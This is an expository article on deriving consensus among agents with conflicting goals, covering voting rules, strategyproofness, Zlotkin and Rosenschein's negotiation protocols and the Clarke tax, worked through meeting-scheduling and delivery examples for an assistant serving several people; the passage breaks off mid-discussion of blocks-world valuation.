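# Deriving consensus among agents with different goals, and what it offers an AI that serves several people

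## What it means for agents with different goals to agree

When several people, or programs working for them, must settle on one course of action but each prefers a different one, they need a rule that turns their preferences into a single decision. Economists and political theorists study such rules under the name of social choice. Around 1990, researchers also began studying them in multi-agent systems, the branch of artificial intelligence in which several programs act in the same environment. These researchers call the outcome a consensus in a loose sense, since the parties need only accept the result and don't have to change their minds.

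Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla share an AI assistant that has to book a meeting for them on Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday. All three are free every day, but Ana and Ben would like Monday, while Carla has a deadline that day and would much rather meet on Wednesday. A consensus procedure takes what each person reports about the four days and returns one day. *The Clarke Tax as a Consensus Mechanism Among Automated Agents* (Ephrati and Rosenschein, 1991) defines a decision procedure this way, as a function from the agents' declared preferences to one of the states into which they could move the world. The word "declared" matters because what an agent reports may differ from what it wants.

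### Faults, errors and conflicts of interest

Computer scientists also use "consensus" for two problems in which nobody's goals conflict. One is in distributed computing, where it means that processors exchanging messages all end up with the same value, even though some of them may crash or misbehave. *The Many Faces of Consensus in Distributed Systems*, a 1992 survey by Turek and Shasha, gives the conditions for a correct protocol: all processors decide on the same value and never revise it, the value was some processor's input, and each processor decides within a finite number of steps. The survey's opening example is also about making an appointment. Alice e-mails Bob to propose lunch at noon, but the mail system sometimes loses messages, and however many acknowledgments they exchange, the sender of the last one cannot know that it arrived.

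The main results in that field concern the faults a system can survive. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved that if processors run at unpredictable speeds and messages can take arbitrarily long, no deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement once even one processor may stop. If processors may act maliciously, agreement becomes impossible when a third of them do so, even if they all run in step. But the participants who follow the protocol share a goal, as Alice and Bob both want the lunch. The theory treats every value that meets the conditions as equally good, so it can't represent the fact that Monday suits Ana and hurts Carla.

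The other problem is pooling advice on a question that has a right answer, such as whether a loan applicant will default. O'Leary (2013), in *Models of Consensus for Multiple Agent Systems*, a 1994 conference paper that went online in 2013, analysed it with a formula that goes back to Condorcet in 1785. A coordinating agent polls *n* advisers and follows the majority. There are two possible answers, equally likely beforehand; each adviser is right with probability *p*, and the advisers err independently. The chance that the majority is right is then the binomial sum

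P = Σ C(n, m) · p^m · (1 − p)^(n − m), for m from the smallest majority up to n,

where C(n, m) counts the ways to pick which *m* advisers are right. With three advisers who are each right 70% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. Five such advisers reach 83.7% and nine reach 90.1%. Below one half the effect reverses: three advisers who are each right 30% of the time give a majority that is right only 21.6% of the time, and adding more of them makes it worse.

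O'Leary then allows advisers to differ in quality. If the good ones are right 70% of the time, adding a weaker group of any size improves the verdict as long as its members are right more than 62% of the time. He also allows one answer to be likelier from the start, and concludes that polling makes sense only if *p* and the answer's prior probability add up to more than 1. That condition seems too strict. Suppose an answer has a prior probability of 20% and each adviser is right 70% of the time. The sum is only 0.9, so the condition rules out polling. Yet by Bayes' theorem, a majority of five independent advisers who endorse the answer is right about 56% of the time, compared with the 36.8% that O'Leary calculates for a single adviser.

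None of this applies to the meeting. The calculation depends on *p*, the chance that a vote matches the truth, and there is no correct day for Carla's vote to match. If Ana and Ben outvote her, that is evidence of what they want, and asking more people would only reveal what more people want. O'Leary's model also doesn't need to allow for lying, since advisers who all care about the right answer have no obvious reason to misreport it, whereas Carla has a reason to misreport what she wants.

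### Scoring the alternatives

Ephrati and Rosenschein assign each agent a number for each possible state, which they call the agent's worth for that state. Suppose the three people's true worths for the four days are as follows, in points that mean the same to everyone.

| Day | Ana | Ben | Carla | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 10 | 9 | 1 | **20** | 90 | 1 |
| Tuesday | 7 | 6 | 3 | 16 | **126** | 3 |
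| Wednesday | 5 | 5 | 4 | 14 | 100 | **4** |
| Thursday | 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 | 32 | 2 |

Thursday is easy to discard because everybody prefers Wednesday. An alternative is Pareto optimal if no other available alternative makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Of the four days, only Thursday fails this test. The test is weak, since Monday passes even though it gives Carla only one point.

Choosing among the remaining days requires a measure of social welfare, which combines everyone's worths into a single score for each day. Monday has the highest sum, Tuesday the highest product and Wednesday the highest minimum. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) gives the sum (the utilitarian criterion) and the minimum (the egalitarian one) as examples of what a robot serving several people might maximise. Under the sum, large gains for Ana and Ben can outweigh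 Carla's loss. Under the minimum, only the worst-off person counts, so Wednesday would still win if Monday were worth a thousand points to Ana. The product falls somewhere between the two. It favours even distributions, and a day that is worth nothing to one person scores zero.

The rules also differ in what they assume about the numbers. Suppose Carla multiplies all of hers by ten. The sum now picks Wednesday and the minimum picks Monday, while the product still picks Tuesday. If she instead adds ten points to every day, the sum's choice stays the same, but the product picks Monday. So the sum needs a common unit, the product needs an agreed zero, and the minimum needs both. Ephrati and Rosenschein use the sum, with worths that agents can trade against one another. We can't tell from the arithmetic whether human preferences come in such units.

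### Why honest reporting is hard to guarantee

The assistant would see only the reported worths, and under each of the three rules somebody can gain by lying. Under the sum, Carla can get Wednesday, her favourite day, by claiming it is worth 11 to her, which raises its total to 21. Under the product, claiming 6 is enough. Under the minimum, Ana can get Tuesday, which she prefers to Wednesday, by reporting that Wednesday is worth 2 to her.

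Making honest reporting a dominant strategy for everyone would rule this out. A dominant strategy is a way of behaving that is at least as good for oneself as any other, whatever the others do. A procedure in which honest reporting is a dominant strategy for everyone is called truthful, or strategyproof. Its practical advantage is that nobody has to guess what the others will report.

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that voting alone is almost never truthful. Their theorem covers rules that always choose exactly one winner without using chance, let voters have any preferences, and allow at least three alternatives to win, each under some combination of votes. Any such rule that is truthful is a dictatorship, meaning one fixed voter's favourite always wins. Endriss notes in his lecture slides, *Strategic Manipulation in Voting* (2024), that the requirement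 of three alternatives is essential. With two, majority voting is truthful, because a vote against one's own favourite can only help the other side.

In a chapter of the *Handbook of Computational Social Choice* (Brandt, Conitzer and colleagues, 2016), Vincent Conitzer and Toby Walsh give a minimal example of a voter who gains by voting dishonestly. Three voters choose among *a*, *b* and *c*. Each names one alternative, the one with the most votes wins, and ties go to the earlier letter. The first voter names *a* and the second names *b*. The third likes *c* best, then *b*, then *a*. If the third voter honestly names *c*, there is a three-way tie and *a* wins, which is the worst result for that voter. Naming *b* instead makes *b* win, which the third voter prefers to *a*. Asking for points instead of names would not help, as Carla's lies show, and Gibbard's result also covers such procedures.

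Conitzer and Walsh list several harms of tactical voting, though they mention the objection that people do it all the time and elections still produce acceptable winners. An alternative that most voters like can lose because everyone believes it has no chance, and afterwards nobody can tell from the votes how popular it was. Well-informed voters get more influence than others. Everyone also puts effort into working out how to vote, which would be unnecessary if nobody voted tactically. Where programs vote for their owners, the advantage would presumably go to whoever has the better program.

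Each way around the theorem gives up one of its conditions. One way is to add payments, so that a person's report affects what they pay as well as which alternative wins. Ephrati and Rosenschein do this with the Clarke tax, which charges each voter for the loss their report imposes on the others. The tax requires everyone to value the money or points in the same simple way, so that a person's net benefit is the value of the outcome minus the charge. This is itself a restriction on preferences, although a mild one when the voters are programs whose designers can build it in.

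Another way is to restrict preferences over the alternatives. Suppose the three have to choose a starting hour, their ideal hours are 9, 11 and 16, and each likes an hour less the further it is from their ideal. Such preferences are called single-peaked. If the assistant takes the median of the reported hours, it books 11. Carla, whose ideal is 16, changes nothing by claiming 18, and if she claims 10, the meeting moves to 10, further from what she wants. If the assistant took the average, which is 12, claiming 18 would move the meeting closer to her ideal. The median rule also works for the four days in the table, where it picks Monday, because everyone's worths fall steadily on either side of a best day. No one gains by misreporting under this rule, but it ignores how strongly Carla objects. Preferences are also not always single-peaked, and Conitzer and Walsh point out that rejecting ballots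 of any other shape would just force voters to misreport.

Another option is a weaker kind of equilibrium, Bayes-Nash, in which honesty is each agent's best policy on average, given a probability distribution over what the others want and the expectation that they will be honest too. In a particular case, a lie might still have served an agent better. The guarantee also depends on those beliefs being accurate, which is a serious weakness when the parties hardly know each other.

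Randomising a voting rule, or choosing one for which a profitable lie is hard to find, helps less than it seems to. Gibbard later showed that a truthful rule with a random element must be a lottery over two sorts of rule, those in which a single voter's ballot decides and those in which only two alternatives can win. Drawing one of the three names and letting that person choose the day is truthful, and perhaps fair over many weeks. Researchers have proved that for some voting rules, finding a profitable lie is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in reasonable time. One such rule is single transferable vote, which eliminates the weakest candidate round by round. But NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and Walsh found in experiments that an algorithm could often manipulate single transferable vote quickly, even with hundreds of candidates.

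### One agent each, or one assistant for all

In the research of the 1990s, each person or organisation (the principal) usually has its own program (the agent) acting on its behalf. *Deriving consensus in multiagent systems* (Ephrati and Rosenschein, 1996) assumes that designers fix the rules of an encounter, and that builders may then construct their agents however they like. The designers cannot rely on goodwill, but they can choose rules under which a selfish builder does best by building an honest agent.

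People have begun to delegate to such agents in experiments with current AI. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) compares AI delegates, which take a person's place in a multi-party negotiation, with AI systems that only advise or coach. There is still little evidence on full delegation. A 2024 review cited in the paper covered more than 100 experiments on humans working with AI, and only a small subset involved any structured handover of decision authority.

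Ana, Ben and Carla's case is different because one agent serves three principals. An assistant can also talk to people who are not its principals. If Ana alone asks it for a slot and it writes to Ben and Carla for their calendars, they are sources of information for Ana's task. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction, and treats users as separate principals when each has goals that the assistant must weigh. It defines the assistant's task as choosing the action with the largest weighted sum of the users' utilities, within limits set by rules on authority and private information. With equal weights and no such limits, the assistant would choose the option with the highest value in the table's sum column.

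Both arrangements may well become more common. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues that once one person can delegate a kind of task to one AI system, others will copy the capability many times, which leads to many agents. It also expects that the more a system can affect, the more parties will want a say in governing it, which leads to many principals.

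In terms of the 1991 model, a shared assistant is the voting procedure and its principals are the agents, so it is now people rather than programs who may be tempted to lie. Fickinger and colleagues observe that a single principal has little reason to lie, because person and robot want the same thing and the person gains by teaching the robot well. With several principals, the robot pursues the group's welfare while each person pursues their own, so a person can gain by misleading it. Fickinger and colleagues use Gibbard's theorems to show that this is true even when people demonstrate what they want instead of voting. In the 1990s setting, designers also fixed the rule before anyone reported anything, whereas language models mostly learn from data in which a single user gives the instructions. This training gives them no rule for weighing Ana against Carla, and Yang and colleagues warn that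 a model may then favour whoever words a request most assertively.

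## Agreement by bargaining, 1985 to 1996

Ephrati and Rosenschein proposed voting as a way to avoid negotiation, which already had a theory that Jeffrey Rosenschein had helped to start. Earlier work on distributed artificial intelligence assumed that all the programs in a system have a common interest. *Deals Among Rational Agents* (Rosenschein and Genesereth, 1985) called such programs "benevolent agents" and dropped the assumption. Its agents have separate goals and cooperate only when they benefit from it. Earlier models of self-interested agents had ruled out communication, so each agent could only reason about what the other would do. Rosenschein and Genesereth let the agents offer each other deals, and found joint actions that benefit both sides but cannot be coordinated without communicating.

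### Deals and the cost of not agreeing

Rosenschein developed this idea with Gilad Zlotkin over the following decade. *Negotiation and Task Sharing Among Autonomous Agents in Cooperative Domains* (1989) introduced a protocol for dividing a set of tasks between two agents. *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains* (1996) built a general theory around it. Zlotkin and Rosenschein's standard example is two postmen who can swap letters before they set out.

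Suppose Ana and Ben each own a shop with a delivery van, and each has an agent to plan the van's route. Both vans start from the same depot. The round trip is 10 km to the harbour, 4 km to the mill and 3 km to the farm. Each place has its own road, so a van must return to the depot between stops. Ana has parcels for all three places, and Ben has parcels for the harbour and the mill. If each van made only its own deliveries, Ana's would drive 17 km and Ben's 14 km.

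A deal divides the stops between the vans so that every parcel arrives. An agent's gain from a deal is the distance its van would have driven alone minus the distance it drives under the deal. If the agents fail to agree, each van delivers its own parcels and both gains are zero. Zlotkin and Rosenschein call this outcome the conflict deal.

A deal is individually rational if neither agent does worse under it than under the conflict deal. The negotiation set consists of the deals that are both individually rational and Pareto optimal, of which there are seven here. It excludes the deal in which Ben's van makes all the deliveries, because Ben would then drive 17 km instead of 14. It also excludes any deal in which both vans visit the same place, since one of them could skip the trip.

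| Ana's van visits | Ben's van visits | Ana's gain | Ben's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| farm | harbour, mill | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| mill | harbour, farm | 13 | 1 | 13 |
| mill, farm | harbour | 10 | 4 | 40 |
| harbour | mill, farm | 7 | 7 | **49** |
| harbour, farm | mill | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| harbour, mill | farm | 3 | 11 | 33 |
| all three | none | 0 | 14 | 0 |

The two gains always add up to 14 km, the length of the duplicate trips to the harbour and the mill. The agents therefore can't choose a deal here by looking for the largest sum, and they have to bargain over how to split the saving.

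### The monotonic concession protocol

In each round of the monotonic concession protocol, both agents propose a deal at the same time. After the first round, each agent must either repeat its last proposal or concede by offering the other more. The agents agree once one offers the other at least as much as the other is asking for. If both do so in the same round with different deals, a coin toss decides between them. If neither concedes in a round, the negotiation ends and the conflict deal takes effect.

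These rules don't determine which agent should concede. For that, Zlotkin and Rosenschein use a criterion from the economist Frederik Zeuthen. Each agent calculates

risk = (gain from its own proposal − gain from the other's proposal) / gain from its own proposal.

The numerator is what the agent would lose by accepting the other's proposal, and the denominator is what it would lose if the talks failed. An agent with a ratio near 1 would lose almost as much by accepting as by letting the talks fail. The agent with the lower ratio therefore concedes, just enough that its ratio is no longer the lower one. If the ratios are equal, both concede.

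In the first round, Ana's agent proposes the deal that gives it 14 and Ben's agent nothing, and Ben's agent proposes the reverse. Either agent would lose its whole gain by giving in, so both values are 1 and both agents concede. The proposals in the second round are 13–1 (Ana's gain first) and 3–11. Ana's agent has a value of (13 − 3)/13 = 0.77 and Ben's has (11 − 1)/11 = 0.91, so Ana's agent concedes and proposes 10–4. This lowers its value to 0.70 and that of Ben's agent to 0.64, so Ben's agent concedes and proposes 4–10. Both values are then 0.60, so both agents concede and meet at 7–7, with Ana's van driving to the harbour and Ben's to the mill and the farm.

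The concession rules lead the agents to the largest product in the table. Ana's proposal gives her agent a gain of a₁ and Ben's agent a gain of b₁, while Ben's proposal gives them a₂ and b₂. Ana's agent has the lower risk value when 1 − a₂/a₁ < 1 − b₁/b₂. Rearranging gives a₁b₁ < a₂b₂, so the agent that has to concede is the one whose proposal has the smaller product of gains. In the second round, for example, Ana's proposal had a product of 13 and Ben's had 33. Each concession must make the product at least as large as the other side's, which moves the proposals towards the maximum.

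John Nash had arrived at the same product in 1950 without modelling any haggling. He listed five conditions for a fair bargain:

- Nobody does worse than they would without an agreement.
- The result is Pareto optimal.
- If the situation is symmetric, both sides gain equally.
- Changing the unit or the zero point of one side's scale makes no difference.
- Removing options that the parties would not have chosen makes no difference either.

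Nash proved that only the deal with the largest product of gains satisfies all five, and John Harsanyi later showed that two players who follow Zeuthen's criterion reach that deal. Nash's proof assumes a continuous range of deals in which any mixture of two deals is also available. Deals that divide up whole stops on a delivery route don't form such a range, and Zlotkin and Rosenschein adopt the deal with the largest product simply as a reasonable outcome.

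The condition about scales solves a problem from the meeting example, where the product rule changed its choice when Carla added ten points to every day. If the rule multiplies gains over the conflict outcome, the extra points also raise her value for not agreeing, so they cancel out.

The protocol always terminates, because there are finitely many deals and every round brings either a concession or the end of the talks. The outcome is Pareto optimal if the agents only propose deals from the negotiation set. Zlotkin and Rosenschein also want the strategy to be in equilibrium with itself, meaning that an agent can't do better by switching strategies while its opponent keeps to this one. Ties make this harder to achieve. Without the farm, 10–4 and 4–10 would tie for the highest product, and an agent that expected its opponent to concede would do better to stand firm. If both stood firm, they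 would get the conflict deal. A rule that treats the agents alike has to settle such a tie by chance.

In this model, agents also lose nothing by taking longer to agree. Kraus and Wilkenfeld (1991) built one in which agents lose value while they negotiate, and showed that the agents can still agree without delay.

### Hidden, phantom and decoy tasks

So far, each agent has known what the other has to deliver. When agents don't know this, they have to declare their tasks before they can work out a deal, and Zlotkin and Rosenschein identify three ways to cheat. An agent can hide a task, invent a "phantom" task that it couldn't produce on request, or invent a "decoy" task that it could produce, for instance by writing a letter on the spot.

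In the delivery example, Ana's agent can gain by hiding a parcel. If it conceals the mill parcel, Ana's van appears to need only 13 km on its own. The largest product of gains is then 6 × 4 = 24, for the deal that sends Ana's van to the mill and the farm and Ben's to the harbour. Ana's van has to take Ben's parcel to the mill and drops off the concealed one while it is there. It drives 7 km, for a true gain of 10 km instead of the 7 km it would gain if the agent declared the parcel.

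A lottery can remove the temptation. In an all-or-nothing deal, one van makes all the deliveries, and a weighted coin determines which. If the declarations are honest, Ana's van makes the full 17 km trip with probability 10/17, so its expected distance is 10 km, a gain of 7 km. Concealing the mill parcel lowers the probability to 8/17, but the other 9 times out of 17, Ana's van still has to drive 4 km to deliver that parcel. Its expected distance is then about 10.1 km, so lying leaves Ana slightly worse off than honesty.

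An agent can profit from a phantom, a task it has invented, when a deal simply divides the tasks. In one of Zlotkin and Rosenschein's examples, two agents both have letters for the same two places. The agent that gets the nearer place gains 4 and the other gains 2, so a coin toss gives each an expected gain of 3. One agent then falsely claims to have another letter for somewhere far beyond the nearer place. The other would never accept that trip, so the liar is certain to get the nearer place and gain 4. If a lottery instead assigns all the deliveries to one agent, the honest agent might have to make them and would ask for the missing letter. A large enough penalty for exposed lies then makes phantoms unprofitable.

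Decoys are harder to deter. In another example, one agent's own round costs 6, the other's costs 4, and a joint round costs 7. If both are honest, an all-or-nothing deal gives each a gain of 1.5. Now suppose the first agent invents a letter for a place that lies on its own round but off the joint one. Its own round still costs 6, but the joint round appears to cost 9. This lowers the first agent's chance of having to make the joint round from 9/14 to 11/18. If it has to go, it skips the invented stop, so its true gain rises to 1.72.

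Whether such lies pay depends on how the costs of tasks combine:

- A domain is subadditive if doing two sets of tasks together never costs more than doing them separately. The postmen's domain is subadditive because they have to return to the post office.
- It is concave if, in addition, an extra task never adds more to a large set of tasks than to a smaller set contained in it. Querying a shared database is like this, and so is delivering post on a road network without loops.
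- It is modular if the cost of two sets together is the sum of their separate costs minus the cost of the tasks they share. Sending faxes is modular, as is the depot with its three separate roads.

The table lists the lies that can benefit an agent in each kind of domain. The results are for two agents and a mechanism that maximises the product of their gains, with a sufficient penalty for discovered phantom tasks in subadditive domains.

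| Domain | Tasks divided outright | Lottery over any division | All-or-nothing lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subadditive | hidden, phantom, decoy | hidden, decoy | decoy |
| Concave | hidden, phantom, decoy | hidden | none |
| Modular | hidden | hidden | none |

So honesty is safe in concave and modular domains if the parties accept a lottery in which one of them does all the work. Owners of delivery vans might accept that if they deal with each other every day and the luck evens out. In subadditive domains, an agent can cheat without knowing the other's tasks. If it knows only that its own tasks require more work than the other's, it can construct a decoy task that may improve its outcome and never worsens it.

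Zlotkin and Rosenschein also define honesty as an equilibrium, in which telling the truth is an agent's best policy if the other agent does too. This guarantee is weaker than that of a truthful mechanism, where honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the other agents do.

### Side effects and real conflicts

Van routes are an example of what Zlotkin and Rosenschein call a task-oriented domain. Each agent has a list of jobs that it could do alone, and neither gets in the other's way, so a deal can only help. Their *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, also from 1996, examined agents whose actions have side effects. In a state-oriented domain, an agent wants the world to be in one of a certain set of states, and another agent's actions may help or hinder it. If a husband and wife both need the car to get to work, neither can simply carry out the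 plan that would be best if they were alone. If he wants to use the garage at the weekend and she drives to a baseball game, she unintentionally frees the garage for him.

In such domains the negotiation set can be empty. In one of the paper's examples, two agents moving blocks could each reach their own goal alone with 2 operations, but reaching both goals takes 8, divided into one role of 2 and another of 6. At least one agent must then do more work than it would alone. Zlotkin and Rosenschein therefore measure gains from a different baseline, the most work an agent would be willing to do for its goal, which they call the goal's worth. A deal is then possible exactly when some joint plan meets two conditions: its total work doesn't exceed the sum of the worths, and its smaller role doesn't take more work than the smaller worth.

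If the worths are 3 and 6, the agents have a surplus of 9 − 8 = 1 to share. The product rule splits it equally with a lottery that gives the less eager agent the light role seven times out of eight. That agent expects to do 2.5 operations and the more eager one 5.5. Agents therefore have an obvious reason to understate their worths. If the more eager agent claims a worth of 5.5, its expected work falls to 5.25, but if it claims less than 5, there is no deal. Zlotkin and Rosenschein compare two mechanisms for private worths, and the one that is more stable against such claims is less efficient.

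When no reachable state satisfies both agents, they can toss a coin for who gets their way. Let *p* be the probability that the first agent wins, *w* the worth an agent places on its goal, and *c* its cost of reaching that goal. The product of the expected gains is p(1 − p)(w₁ − c₁)(w₂ − c₂), which is largest at p = ½ regardless of *w* and *c*. An agent that stands to gain a hundred times as much as the other therefore still wins only half the time. Maximizing the sum of the expected gains would instead make that agent win every time, and payments could then compensate the loser, but this model excludes payments.

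The agents can often do better by working together before they toss the coin. In a semi-cooperative deal, they carry out a joint plan to reach an intermediate state, toss a coin there, and let the winner continue alone. Suppose two agents want the same pair of blocks swapped but disagree about where a third block should go. Each goal is worth 12 and would take 10 operations to reach alone. Tossing a coin at the start gives each agent an expected gain of ½ × (12 − 10) = 1. If they first do the swap together, with 2 operations each, the winner needs only 2 more, and the expected gain is ½ × (12 − 2) − 2 = 3. The paper prints 4 for this case, which leaves out the loser's share of the swap, but its general formula gives 3.

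Agents may prefer a semi-cooperative deal even when another agreement would satisfy everybody. In a larger blocks example, a joint plan achieves both agents' goals and gives each a gain of 2. If they cooperate only on the part they have in common and then toss a coin, the winner gains 12 and the loser loses 4, an average gain of 4, so agents that maximise expected gain prefer the gamble. This happens only when the goals are worth little more than the work of achieving them, but it shows how much the theory relies on the assumption that agents care only about averages, since many people would take the certain gain of 2.

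In a worth-oriented domain, each agent assigns every state a value, rather than only judging whether it meets the agent's goal. The meeting is an example, since Tuesday is acceptable to Carla but not ideal. Compromise becomes easier because an agent can accept part of what it wants. The results about lies in task-oriented domains don't automatically carry over to worth-oriented or state-oriented domains.

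### When one assistant computes the bargain

An assistant that serves several people can skip the concessions if it knows how much each option, including no agreement, is worth to each person. It can discard the options that leave someone worse off than no agreement would, then pick the remaining option with the largest product of gains. If having no meeting is worth zero to each of Ana, Ben and Carla, the assistant picks Tuesday.

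The calculation works for three people as well as for two, but it loses part of its justification. Zlotkin and Rosenschein restrict most of their analysis to two agents and leave larger groups to separate work on coalitions. With three people, two may prefer a deal that excludes the third. If Ana and Ben would be equally happy to meet on Monday without Carla, they have no reason to settle for Tuesday.

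The assistant also needs a fallback outcome, and the result can depend heavily on it. Suppose Carla is allowed to skip the meeting and values skipping it at 3.5. Monday and Tuesday are then worse for her than skipping, so only Wednesday remains. The assistant knows the 3.5 only from Carla, so she can misreport that too. Someone who likes the status quo is in an even stronger position. In the state-oriented model, an agent whose goal is already met at the outset lets the talks fail rather than risk a coin toss.

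The assistant's designers could set the fallback themselves, for example by having the assistant draw one of the three names and book that person's favourite day. On average, the draw is worth 8.3 to Ana, 7.7 to Ben and 2 to Carla. Ana and Ben value every day except Monday less than the draw, and Carla values Monday less than the draw, so no day is acceptable to all three and the assistant would have to hold the draw.

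## Agreement by voting with a tax, 1991

The agents that bargained over the delivery routes knew each other's tasks, so either of them could have calculated the deal they ended up with. Ephrati and Rosenschein argue more generally that once a group knows everyone's preferences and has a criterion for the best outcome, it can calculate that outcome. Negotiation is useful mainly because offers and concessions gradually reveal what each party wants. If agents had a reason to state their preferences honestly at the start, they would have much less need to negotiate.

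Ephrati and Rosenschein add that the argument only works if preferences stay fixed during the talks. If agents learn from each other and change their minds, the talks do more than reveal what they already wanted. The argument also assumes that the largest sum is the right criterion. Bargaining also divides the gains, but a vote for the largest sum doesn't determine how to divide them. It wouldn't settle which deal the two delivery vans should choose, for example, because all their deals had the same total.

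### From sealed bids to the Clarke tax

Sealed bidding is a simple way to let voters express how strongly they feel. Each voter bids a positive or negative amount of money on every alternative, and the alternative with the highest total wins. Voters who bid positive amounts on the winner pay what they bid, and some of the money goes to those who bid negative amounts on it. But a voter who expects its favourite to win anyway can save money by bidding less. If the voter has misjudged the others, a worse alternative may win. Economists call this the free-rider problem, and for many years they believed it had no solution.

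In 1971, Edward Clarke published a scheme that keeps the bids and still chooses the outcome with the highest total, but changes what voters pay. A voter pays only if its vote changes the outcome, and the charge equals the others' combined loss from that change. Rosenschein says on his Hebrew University web page that his group was the first to bring this mechanism into artificial intelligence.

The tax removes Carla's reason to lie about the meeting. If she, Ana and Ben report honestly, Monday wins with 20 points. It would also win if any one of them didn't vote, so nobody pays. Carla can still get Wednesday by claiming it is worth 11 to her. But Ana and Ben together value Monday at 19 and Wednesday at 10, so she would pay 9 points for a day worth only 4 to her. She is better off with Monday, which is worth 1 to her and costs nothing.

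In general, let dᵢ(k) be the worth that voter *i* declares for alternative *k*. The group chooses the alternative k* with the largest sum of declared worths. Voter *i* then pays

tᵢ = max over k of Σⱼ≠ᵢ dⱼ(k) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ dⱼ(k*).

The first term is the highest total the others could have had without voter *i*, and the second is the total they actually get. The tax is therefore never negative, and it is zero whenever the others would have chosen k* by themselves.

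If the group is deciding who gets a single object, the formula makes the highest bidder pay the second-highest bid. William Vickrey had analysed that kind of auction ten years before Clarke. Tideman and Plassmann's *Efficient Collective Decision-Making, Marginal Cost Pricing, and Quadratic Voting* (2016) traces the development from Vickrey's auction through the mechanisms of Theodore Groves and Clarke to quadratic voting, where people can buy extra votes at a rising price.

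The proof that honesty is a dominant strategy takes only a few lines, and lecture slides by Nisarg Shah give it in much the same form. Let vᵢ(k) be voter *i*'s true worth for alternative *k*. The voter's net benefit is the true worth of the chosen alternative minus the tax:

vᵢ(k*) − tᵢ = [vᵢ(k*) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ dⱼ(k*)] − max over k of Σⱼ≠ᵢ dⱼ(k).

The last term depends only on the other voters' declarations, so voter *i* can't influence it. The voter therefore wants the group to choose whichever alternative makes the expression in brackets largest. An honest report achieves this because the group's rule then maximises that same expression, so lying can't make the voter better off.

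This guarantee holds even if the other voters lie, unlike those in Zlotkin and Rosenschein's negotiation models. Ephrati and Rosenschein slightly overstate the result when they write that telling the truth is a voter's only dominant strategy. A voter who adds the same number to all its true worths does just as well, because this changes neither the winner nor anybody's tax.

### Five voters and three states

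The 1991 paper illustrates the tax with five voters who choose among three states. The table below uses a later version of the example, without negative numbers, from Ephrati, Zlotkin and Rosenschein's *A Non-manipulable Meeting Scheduling System* (1994). The winning total is in bold.

| Voter | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Totals without this voter | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 3 | 42 | 98, **167**, **167** | 0 |
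| 2 | 0 | 48 | 60 | **161**, 122, 149 | 12 |
| 3 | 27 | 60 | 21 | 134, 110, **188** | 0 |
| 4 | 18 | 21 | 69 | 143, **149**, 140 | 9 |
| 5 | 53 | 38 | 17 | 108, 132, **192** | 0 |
| Sum | 161 | 170 | **209** | | 21 |

State 3 wins with 209. Without voter 2, state 1 would have won with 161. The other four voters value state 3 at only 149, so voter 2's vote leaves them 12 worse off, and voter 2 pays a tax of 12. Without voter 4, state 2 would have beaten state 3 by 149 to 140, so voter 4 pays 9. Without voter 1, states 2 and 3 would have tied, so voter 1 pays nothing, however the group breaks the tie. Economists call voters 2 and 4 pivotal. *The VCG Mechanism*, a set of lecture slides from the University of British Columbia, notes that the procedure is also known as the pivot mechanism because only pivotal voters pay.

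Exaggerating doesn't help. Voter 3 likes state 2 best, and could make it win by claiming it is worth 100 instead of 60. The tax would then be 188 − 110 = 78, which would leave voter 3 with 60 − 78 = −18, compared with 21 for an honest vote.

Understating doesn't help either. If voter 4 claims to like state 3 less, its tax stays at 9 as long as state 3 wins, because the amount depends on what the others declared. If voter 4 lowers its claim below 30, state 2 wins instead. Voter 4 then pays no tax but ends up with 21 instead of 69 − 9 = 60.

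### Three ways to value a state

Human voters can be asked what an outcome is worth to them, but a program needs a method for working it out. Ephrati and Rosenschein compare three methods in the blocks world, a standard toy problem in which agents rearrange blocks. There are four blocks (W, G, R and B) and four numbered places, and every move costs 1. A block in a stack counts as being in the place where the stack stands. The agents have these goals:

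- Agent 1 wants G in place 3 and W in place 2.
- Agent 2 wants W on G and R on W.
- Agent 3 wants B on W and W in place 3.

From the starting position, the three agents would need 2, 3 and 4 moves to reach their goals alone. Ephrati and Rosenschein set the value of each agent's goal equal to the number of moves that agent would need. The table shows four of the six states the agents vote on, since the other two do not win under any method. Each sum lists the state's worth to agents 1, 2 and 3, in that order.

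| State | Arrangement | All or nothing | Partial satisfaction | Future cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R on W in place 2, G in place 3 | 2 + 0 + 0 = 2 | 2 + 1.5 + 0 = 3.5 | 2 + 0 − 1 = 1 |
| 2 | R on W on G in place 3 | 0 + 3 + 0 = 3 | 1 + 3 + 2 = 6 | 0 + 3 + 2 = 5 |
| 3 | W on G in place 3, nothing on W | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 | 1 + 1.5 + 2 = 4.5 | 1 + 2 + 3 = **6** |
| 4 | B on W on G in place 3 | 0 + 0 + 4 = **4** | 1 + 1.5 + 4 = **6.5** | 0 + 1 + 4 = 5 |

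Under the all-or-nothing method, an agent assigns the full value of its goal to any state that achieves it and zero to all others. State 4 wins because agent 3's goal has the highest value. Agent 3 pays a tax of 3 because, without its vote, agent 2 would have got state 2. This method doesn't allow compromise, so unless some state achieves several goals at once, the agent with the most valuable goal gets everything it wants.

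Under partial satisfaction, each condition in a goal contributes an equal share of the goal's value. State 4 wins again, but only by 6.5 to 6. Without agent 3, the others would choose state 2, which they value at 4, over state 4, which they value at 2.5, so agent 3 pays a tax of 1.5. An agent can now give a state credit for achieving part of its goal, but the credit can be misleading. Agent 2 values state 1 at 1.5 because R is on W, but to finish its goal it would have to take R off before putting W on G. The method also has no negative worths, so an agent can't show that one bad state is worse than another.

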